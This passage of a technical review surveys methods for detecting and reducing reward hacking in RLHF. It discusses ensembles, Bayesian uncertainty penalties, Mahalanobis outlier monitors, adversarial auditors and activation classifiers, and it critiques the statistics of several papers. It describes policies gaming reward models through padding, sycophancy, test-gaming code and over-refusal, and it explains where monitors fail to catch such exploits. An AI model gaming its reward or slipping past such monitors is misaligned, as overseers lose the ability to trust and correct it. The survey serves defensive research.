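Over-optimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.01 stopped the fall in gold reward and had almost no effect on the level the policy reached. With a single reward model, stopping the fall took a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered that level. Both rules still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

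*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) looked for an ensemble that needs fewer computing resources. It compared an ordinary reward model, three separate models, and one model with three linear output layers. The reward models and the policy had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In results averaged over three seeds, the model with three output layers reduced the over-optimization that appeared with a single score.

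Both studies took their original labels from a gold model, and Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random. The labels therefore contained no systematic human bias for all the members to learn. If real annotators favor long answers or answers that agree with the user, every member trained on their labels will tend to do the same.

### Different pretraining seeds

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, got negative results with reward ensembles. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

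Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions of each size differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering helpfully in a dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with their source. The first two used human preference labels, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another.

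On held-out data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Their differences appeared only under optimization. When one model chose the best of $n$ outputs, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices significantly lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored those choices higher, which suggests that they shared many of its errors. The gap persisted in the largest models. At every size, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 outputs was best more than half the time on the Reddit and helpfulness tasks.

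The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds gave better results than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both kinds beat single models. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger T5 reward model and also with Google's PaLM 2, because the larger T5 model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles and might have shared their errors.

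Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate exploitation. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Dialogue policies overused formulaic answer formats. The members made similar errors about these outputs, probably in part because they were all trained on the same labels. Changing the pretraining seed varies what a model learns before it is trained on the labels, but it cannot correct a pattern in the labels. It also takes a lot of compute, since each member needs its own pretraining run.

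### Single-model alternatives

The Laplace approximation that Yang and colleagues used needs only one reward model. The added weights it covers are called low-rank adapters. For each weight matrix $W_0$, the adapter adds the product $BA$ of two narrow matrices, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. The approximation gives a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for these weights. The variance of an output's reward is then

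$$\Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^\top\,\Sigma\;g(x,y)$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights. The variance is large when the score depends strongly on weights that the labels leave uncertain. Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either this variance or its square root from the reward.

A 2024 paper tested Laplace penalties with a 70-million-parameter reward model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, selecting from up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary reward model, gold reward eventually fell as the number of answers grew. The penalties raised gold reward, and the variance penalty perhaps worked slightly better. An ensemble clearly outperformed the ordinary model, and an ensemble with Laplace penalties did better still. The paper's conclusion claims a similar gain in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only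 best-of-$n$.

The combined method treats the members as independent and gives their average reward a variance of

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \Lambda_i$$

for $n$ members. Five members with a variance of 1 each produce a combined variance of 0.2. If their errors were identical, the correct figure would still be 1, so the method can become more confident merely by adding copies of the same error. The formula also leaves out the differences between the members' average scores. The penalty therefore uses each member's own uncertainty but no ensemble disagreement.

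*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes the form of the reward. A network represents each output with 1,024 non-negative factors, $\theta$, and the reward is their weighted sum, $\theta^\top\Phi$. The weights $\Phi$ are also non-negative and are the same for all outputs. The prior favors values near zero for most factors and weights, and training learns an approximate posterior for both. This is meant to make the reward depend on a few meaningful factors and give almost no weight to factors that track superficial features.

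They compared this model's accuracy with that of an ordinary reward model and an ensemble on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

| Base model | Training pairs | Ordinary model | Ensemble | Non-negative Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
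| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 77.5% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

The Bayesian model also relied less on length. On pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the ordinary model. Ensemble members tend to share this kind of bias, so changing the form of the reward may help where adding members does not. Training an 8-billion-parameter Bayesian model took only 1.3% longer than training an ordinary one.

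These results don't show how much the posterior contributed, because the sparse, non-negative form of the reward changed at the same time. The training objective also gives the term that ties the posterior to the prior a weight of 0.00001, while the standard weight for the factors of an individual output is one. The spread of the fitted distribution is therefore not a reliable measure of Bayesian uncertainty.

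The evidence from policy training is weaker than the paper suggests. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models, but the individual scores in their table imply average gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension, account for about 7.0 of the 7.5 points. The table includes no policy trained with an ensemble. Separately, two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the first trained policy to its starting model 51% of the time, with 18% ties. The human comparison supports the claim that training helped, but does not show that the policy exploited its reward less than it would have with another reward model.

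### Comparing the uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ* compared four methods on the same footing:

- 20 small networks that score outputs from the internal state of one shared language model
- eight low-rank adapters, each with its own output layer
- dropout, with 20 random patterns of switched-off units
- a Bayesian linear output layer with a Laplace approximation

The researchers trained each method on three preference data sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and evaluated it on RewardBench. The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers used adapters and dropout only with models of up to 4 billion.

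Each method put an interval around every answer's score. A ranking of two answers counted as confident if their intervals did not overlap. The main metric rewarded confident rankings that were correct and penalized confident rankings that were wrong.

The Bayesian linear layer did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks on one of the data sets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice between these methods. Both worked much better on a language model already trained as a reward model than on a general-purpose one. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

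For two representative base models, every method had an expected calibration error below 0.1. The errors were similar partly because the researchers had excluded settings whose calibration error exceeded 0.05 during tuning. They also left out reinforcement learning, so that other features of policy training would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Developers can therefore use the comparison to see which methods work well on ordinary pairs, but a policy may produce outputs very different from those pairs.

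To save computation, *RewardUQ* weights all training pairs equally in its Bayesian linear layer, whereas the full Laplace approximation gives less weight to pairs whose outcome the model predicts confidently. With equal weights, the estimated uncertainty depends only on the internal representations of the training outputs, and reversing every label would not change it. It therefore measures how unfamiliar an output is, but not whether the labels conflict about it.

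### Does disagreement detect exploitation?

An ensemble can reduce exploitation even if nobody uses the disagreement between its members. Averaging alone cancels some of their separate errors, and in the best-of-$n$ experiment with clean labels, the mean produced gains similar to those from the two rules that penalize disagreement. The noisy-label experiment is better evidence that disagreement carries information, because gold reward fell under the mean but not under the other two rules. But it measured the average quality of the selected outputs, not how often a high spread would correctly flag an exploited output or wrongly flag a good one.

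A direct test would record the spread, the learned reward and the gold reward of each output during policy training. The researchers could then check whether outputs with a larger spread are more overrated than others with similar learned rewards. They would also need to count false alarms on good but unfamiliar outputs. The usual experiments with gold rewards already produce most of these numbers, so the test would take little extra work.

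Eisenstein and colleagues come closer to testing whether disagreement can detect exploitation. Every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, they sampled five summaries per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and both longer training and a weak penalty favor exploitation. Agreement was also substantially lower between models from different pretraining runs.

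Agreement between reward models can fall even when the models get no worse. Suppose two models score summaries with independent errors of variance 1. If the true quality of the summaries for a prompt has variance 4, the models' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If training makes the summaries more alike, so that their true quality has variance 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. A developer who tracks agreement should therefore also track how much the outputs differ, or have the ensemble rescore a fixed mixture of old and new outputs.

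A simpler monitor uses one reward model for training and another for measurement. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data. Both scores rose during reinforcement learning, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the exploitation, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

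Disagreement can also cause false alarms, as it apparently did for the best checkpoints in three of the Atari games.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement and exploitation in the same training runs. They first trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly this method keeps the policy near its starting point. The paper uses "conservative" to mean a high $\beta$, not a cautious rule for combining scores. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the gold measure.

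| $\beta$ | Total exploitation | Average ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Runs with more conservative initial training thus showed more exploitation and more disagreement. The paper also reports that disagreement and exploitation rose and fell together within each run, but describes the correlations only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest".

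The evidence is weak. Three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of significance at the 5% level cannot be right. The second stage also used a KL coefficient that grew with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their initial training.

The measure of exploitation could also make the run with the lowest $\beta$ look less exploitative than it was. It divides each reward by its starting value, subtracts the gold measure from the learned reward, and adds up only the positive differences. In that run, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy used as the divisor was zero or nearly zero. Such negative values add nothing to the total.

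The more conservative policies produced answers slightly closer to the reward models' training data, with an average distance of about 0.163 at the highest $\beta$ and 0.175 at the lowest, even though the reward models disagreed more about those answers. Sahoo and colleagues had expected these policies' answers to be further from the training data.

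## Detecting outputs unlike the training data

A policy that exploits its reward model often produces unusual outputs, such as the strings of "quality and quality" in the first section. Out-of-distribution detection looks for them by measuring each output's distance from a reference set, usually the starting policy's outputs or the reward model's training data. It needs no new labels and, unlike ensemble disagreement, only one reward model. However, it does not measure how bad an output is.

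### Distance from the starting policy

The simplest measure is the KL divergence between the current and starting policies. Developers who train with a KL penalty already compute it, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists it as a low-compute way to notice a large overall shift in a policy's outputs.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward eventually fell as the divergence grew, so a large divergence is a reason for concern. But the divergence at which gold reward peaks depends on the reward model. In their best-of-$n$ formula, halving the exploitation coefficient $\beta$ quadruples that divergence. In their reinforcement learning formula, raising $\alpha/\beta$ from 2 to 4 increases it from about 7 nats to about 400. A developer who knows only the divergence can't tell which side of the peak the policy is on.

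The divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs cite their sources, which people like, and another 0.1% contain a flaw that the reward model overrates. Raising either share to 96%, with nothing else changed, gives the same divergence of about 6.5 nats.

Exploits that use already common behavior produce little KL divergence from the original policy. If a policy agrees with users' false beliefs 40% of the time and training doubles that to 80%, the divergence can be as low as 0.33 nats, about half the 0.64 nats that the usual formula gives for best-of-4 selection.

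Limiting the KL divergence prevents some improvement along with some exploitation. *InfoRM* (2024) tested this with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels with 25% noise. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.001 made training more stable, but raising it further lowered the final gold reward.

### Mahalanobis distance

KL divergence describes a whole policy. To flag individual outputs, an analyst can represent each one as a vector $s$ of $d$ numbers, such as a reward model's internal state, and proceed as follows:

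1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference outputs' vectors.
2. For each new output, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

3. Convert it to a p-value, $p=\Pr(\chi^2_d \ge D^2)$. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, $D^2$ for an ordinary output follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.
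4. Flag the output if $p$ is below a threshold such as 0.01.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose the only features are an answer's length and its number of useful facts, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. An answer two standard deviations above average on both has $D^2=4.2$ and a p-value of 0.12. An equally long answer whose number of facts is two standard deviations below average has $D^2=80$ and a p-value of about $4\times10^{-18}$.

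This is a predictive check on outputs instead of labels, the alternative mentioned in the section on posterior predictive checks. The fitted normal distribution takes the place of the reward model, vectors drawn from it are the replicated data, and $D^2$ is the discrepancy. The check compares outputs only with other outputs, so it needs no labels but can't tell whether an unusual output is good or bad.

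*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for policies trained on rewards from an automatic checker. The proof covers a monitor that has access to every prompt, response, reward and policy update, but not to which responses are truly correct. If this record fits both an account of correctness in which the policy exploits the checker and one in which it doesn't, the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The same reasoning applies to learned rewards, because a record of outputs and scores doesn't determine what people would have preferred.

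The chi-squared p-value also treats the estimated mean and covariance as exact. With 128 features and 1,000 reference outputs, about 14% of new ordinary outputs would have p-values below the 0.01 threshold. With 10,000 reference outputs, the rate drops to 1.4%. A full posterior predictive check accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates with an $F$ distribution, which restores the 1% rate if the vectors are normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of out-of-distribution detectors for reinforcement learning, lists sensitivity to the covariance estimate as a main weakness of Mahalanobis distance, along with the assumption that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud.

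### InfoRM and its outlier probability

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied Mahalanobis distance to exploited rewards. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each output into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. For each preference pair, training maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)-\beta\sum_{x}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

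where the sum covers both outputs and $p(s\mid x)$ is the distribution that the network assigns to an output's vector. The second term pulls these distributions toward the same standard normal, so the vectors tend to keep only details that help predict preferences.

The method fits a mean and covariance to the starting policy's outputs. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the current policy's outputs with a p-value below 0.01. Among 1,000 ordinary outputs, about 10 should fall below 0.01 by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. Chance could therefore plausibly explain a count of 15, but not 100.

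Miao and colleagues tested the method on four language models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and 15 datasets of prompts. GPT-4 labeled an output as exploited if it was badly repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. They report that, for every combination of model and dataset, exploited outputs lay much further from the reference outputs than the trained policy's other outputs did. On one model and dataset, they also tried Euclidean distances, which overlapped heavily between the two groups, and cosine distances, which bunched near zero. These results are plots of distances and don't include detection or false-alarm rates, so they don't show how MOP would compare with ensemble disagreement as a detector.

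As a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using MOP to decide when to stop training gave a better Llama2-7B policy than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty, as judged by GPT-4 on two datasets.

The earlier *InfoRM* paper gives an explicit stopping rule for a different index. This index groups the policy's outputs into clusters and adds up the distances from each cluster's center to the nearest output of the starting policy, weighted by cluster size. Training stops when the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change. In one run, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700. The rule ignores the direction of change, so a sudden fall would also stop training. According to the paper, the signal arrives with some delay and requires running the models on test prompts.

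Both papers found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to exploitation. A developer can still train the policy on an ordinary reward model and use a separate InfoRM as the monitor, as Miao and colleagues did. But if both reward models are trained on the same labels, and annotators favored long answers, compression won't remove length, because length helps predict those labels.

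Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. For a linear reward, they derive nearly the same penalty by giving each output the lowest reward in a confidence region around the fitted weights. The penalty is therefore closely related to the variance penalties in the previous section, and it too offers little protection when the learned reward is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. On Llama2-7B, GPT-4 judged the policy trained with the penalty better than the one trained without it in 28.2% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and worse in 24.2%. On harmlessness prompts, where some exploitation had remained with InfoRM alone, the figures were 39.2% and 16.3%.

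### Normality and the choice of judge

The chi-squared test requires normally distributed reference vectors. Miao and colleagues approximate this by filtering out vectors outside a high-probability region, but some future ordinary outputs will still fall outside it. Suppose 5% of ordinary outputs have vectors spread twice as widely as the rest in all 128 directions. If the filter removes these from the reference set, the test will flag nearly all such outputs in future, and 1,000 ordinary outputs will produce about 60 flags instead of 10.

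A developer can avoid the normality assumption by setting aside another 1,000 outputs from the starting policy, computing their distances, and using the 99th percentile as the threshold. The two policies should answer the same kinds of prompts, since a new topic can also make an output look unusual.

The use of GPT-4 as the judge raises a separate problem. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two experts review 200 dialogue outputs, and the experts agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the outputs exploited the reward. If only five did, a judge that never flagged anything would also have scored 97.5%. The experts also worked from predefined descriptions of excessive caution, redundancy and departure from the user's intent, faults that tend to make an output conspicuous. The descriptions did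 not cover flattery or plausible false details, so the tests provide little evidence about whether distance detects them.

The same paper proposes another internal warning signal, energy loss, which is the sum of the absolute activations entering the policy's final layer minus the sum leaving it. Energy loss grew during training and was larger for outputs that exploited the reward than for normal ones. For summaries, where GPT-4 had trouble identifying exploitation, the researchers labeled outputs as exploitation if InfoRM marked them as outliers. The experts agreed with those labels in 95% of 200 cases, but the summarization results still mostly compare one internal signal with another.

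Newer language models can be fairly accurate judges, but accuracy varies widely between models. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark, reports false-positive rates of 2.2% for a Gemini model, 3.5% for a Qwen model and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined why such judges miss exploits in code. The judges relied too much on signs that the user in the transcript was satisfied, and they often treated degenerate solutions as poor engineering rather than exploits.

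### Ordinary exploits and unusual improvements

A distance test can miss modest padding. Under the reward model from the length example, a policy that adds 100 words of filler to every answer gains one point of learned reward without improving its answers. If the lengths of reference answers have a standard deviation of 100 words, this filler lengthens each answer by only one standard deviation.

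If length is one of 128 independent features, this padding raises the share of flagged outputs from 1% to about 1.2%. Even 300 words of filler raise it only to about 4%, because random variation in the other 127 features hides the change. A test of length alone, also with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 66% of the answers with 300 words of filler. As with predictive checks on labels, a discrepancy aimed at a suspected fault can be far more sensitive than a general one. But the length test would also flag answers that are longer because they contain more useful facts.

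Suppose a policy learns to cite its sources, and people strongly prefer the new answers. If the citations move every output by eight standard deviations along one of the 128 features, the test flags about 86% of the outputs, and a developer who relied on MOP for early stopping would discard a real improvement. The percentile bound failed similarly in Breakout, where it rated the best policy far below one that did nothing.

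Ranking training runs by their distance from the training data can even put them in the wrong order. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiments, the run with the most measured exploitation produced the answers closest to the reward model's training data. They measured cosine distance from the average of a small reference sample, sized at the square root of the number of training examples (245 for a set of 60,000). Cosine distance also worked poorly for Miao and colleagues, so a better measure might have given a different order.

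A developer can resolve both errors by having people judge some of the policy's flagged outputs and some unflagged ones with high learned rewards. Judging only the flagged outputs would not reveal the padding.

### Polynomaly

Early work on this problem compared what policies do rather than how a reward model represents their outputs. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced Polynomaly, a benchmark built on simulations of traffic and the response to COVID-19, with rewards that were hand-written rather than learned. In one traffic task, the reward was average speed instead of commute time. Small policies merged their cars onto a highway, but larger ones stopped the cars before the merge, which kept highway traffic fast but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

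A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have verified to be acceptable but not optimal, and must classify unknown policies as acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measure the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence, or with Hellinger distance, then take the mean or range of these values over the run.

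The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Acceptable, problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: goals wrongly weighted | 3, 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 7, 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
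| Merging: speed instead of commute time | 16, 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: goals wrongly weighted | 3, 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19: political cost ignored | 7, 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The samples are also very small. The COVID-19 task has only 42 pairs of one acceptable and one problematic policy, so 88.1% means 37 pairs in the right order and 45.2% means 19. Pan and colleagues also report the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. All three detectors scored 0.824 on the first task, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score because seven were problematic.

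Later experiments on games, simulated robots and navigation also found general anomaly detectors mediocre. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports F1 scores of about 65% to 70% for established methods and 80.0% for its own six detectors of specific exploits. The comparison favors its own detectors because two of them use the true objective.

### Classifiers trained on exploits

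Pan and colleagues warned that if developers use a detector during training, the policy will optimize against it too. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds this contest into the detector's training. One policy, the Hacker, learns to earn high rewards from a frozen reward model while evading a classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor learns to recognize the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal state. Developers then train a new policy on the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the output is genuine. The formula assumes positive rewards, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero would raise it.

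The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy abandoned correct answers in a test where the user disagreed, and code gaming is the share of solutions that GPT-4 judged to exploit the tests.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Response length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
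| With KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of exploitation the most and kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's outputs achieved much of the same reduction, so much of the benefit came from having examples of exploits. Beigi and colleagues also compared the Auditor with a method that finds exploits through disagreement between reward models. They attribute that method's weaker results on sycophancy and code to biases the reward models shared because they had the same training data.

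These figures describe the trained policies and don't measure how often the Auditor judged an output correctly. The Auditor's training labels may also penalize novelty. Beigi and colleagues treat a Hacker output as an exploit if it scores higher than the answer people preferred and differs from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. A new kind of answer that is better than the preferred one could also meet both conditions.

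*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function by comparing a trained policy's outputs with those of baseline models, then splits the reward into many small, interpretable features. It reports over 90% precision in detecting exploited outputs and an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. Precision depends on how common exploitation is. A detector with 90% precision and 80% recall on an evenly split test set has a false-positive rate of about 9%. If only 1% of a policy's outputs were exploited, about 11 of every 12 flags from that detector would be false alarms.

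Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, monitored the policy's activations while it generated text. They fine-tuned one version of each of three language models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on ordinary instructions and another on examples of exploitation, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart. They tested the classifier on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. When 5% of the data was exploitation examples, its F1 scores against GPT-4o's labels were 0.76 for Llama, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.91 for Falcon.

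The classifier therefore worked on versions it had not been trained on. But those versions learned to exploit from ready-made examples rather than by optimizing a learned reward. The two training sets also differed in ways other than exploitation, so the classifier may partly detect which data a model was trained on.
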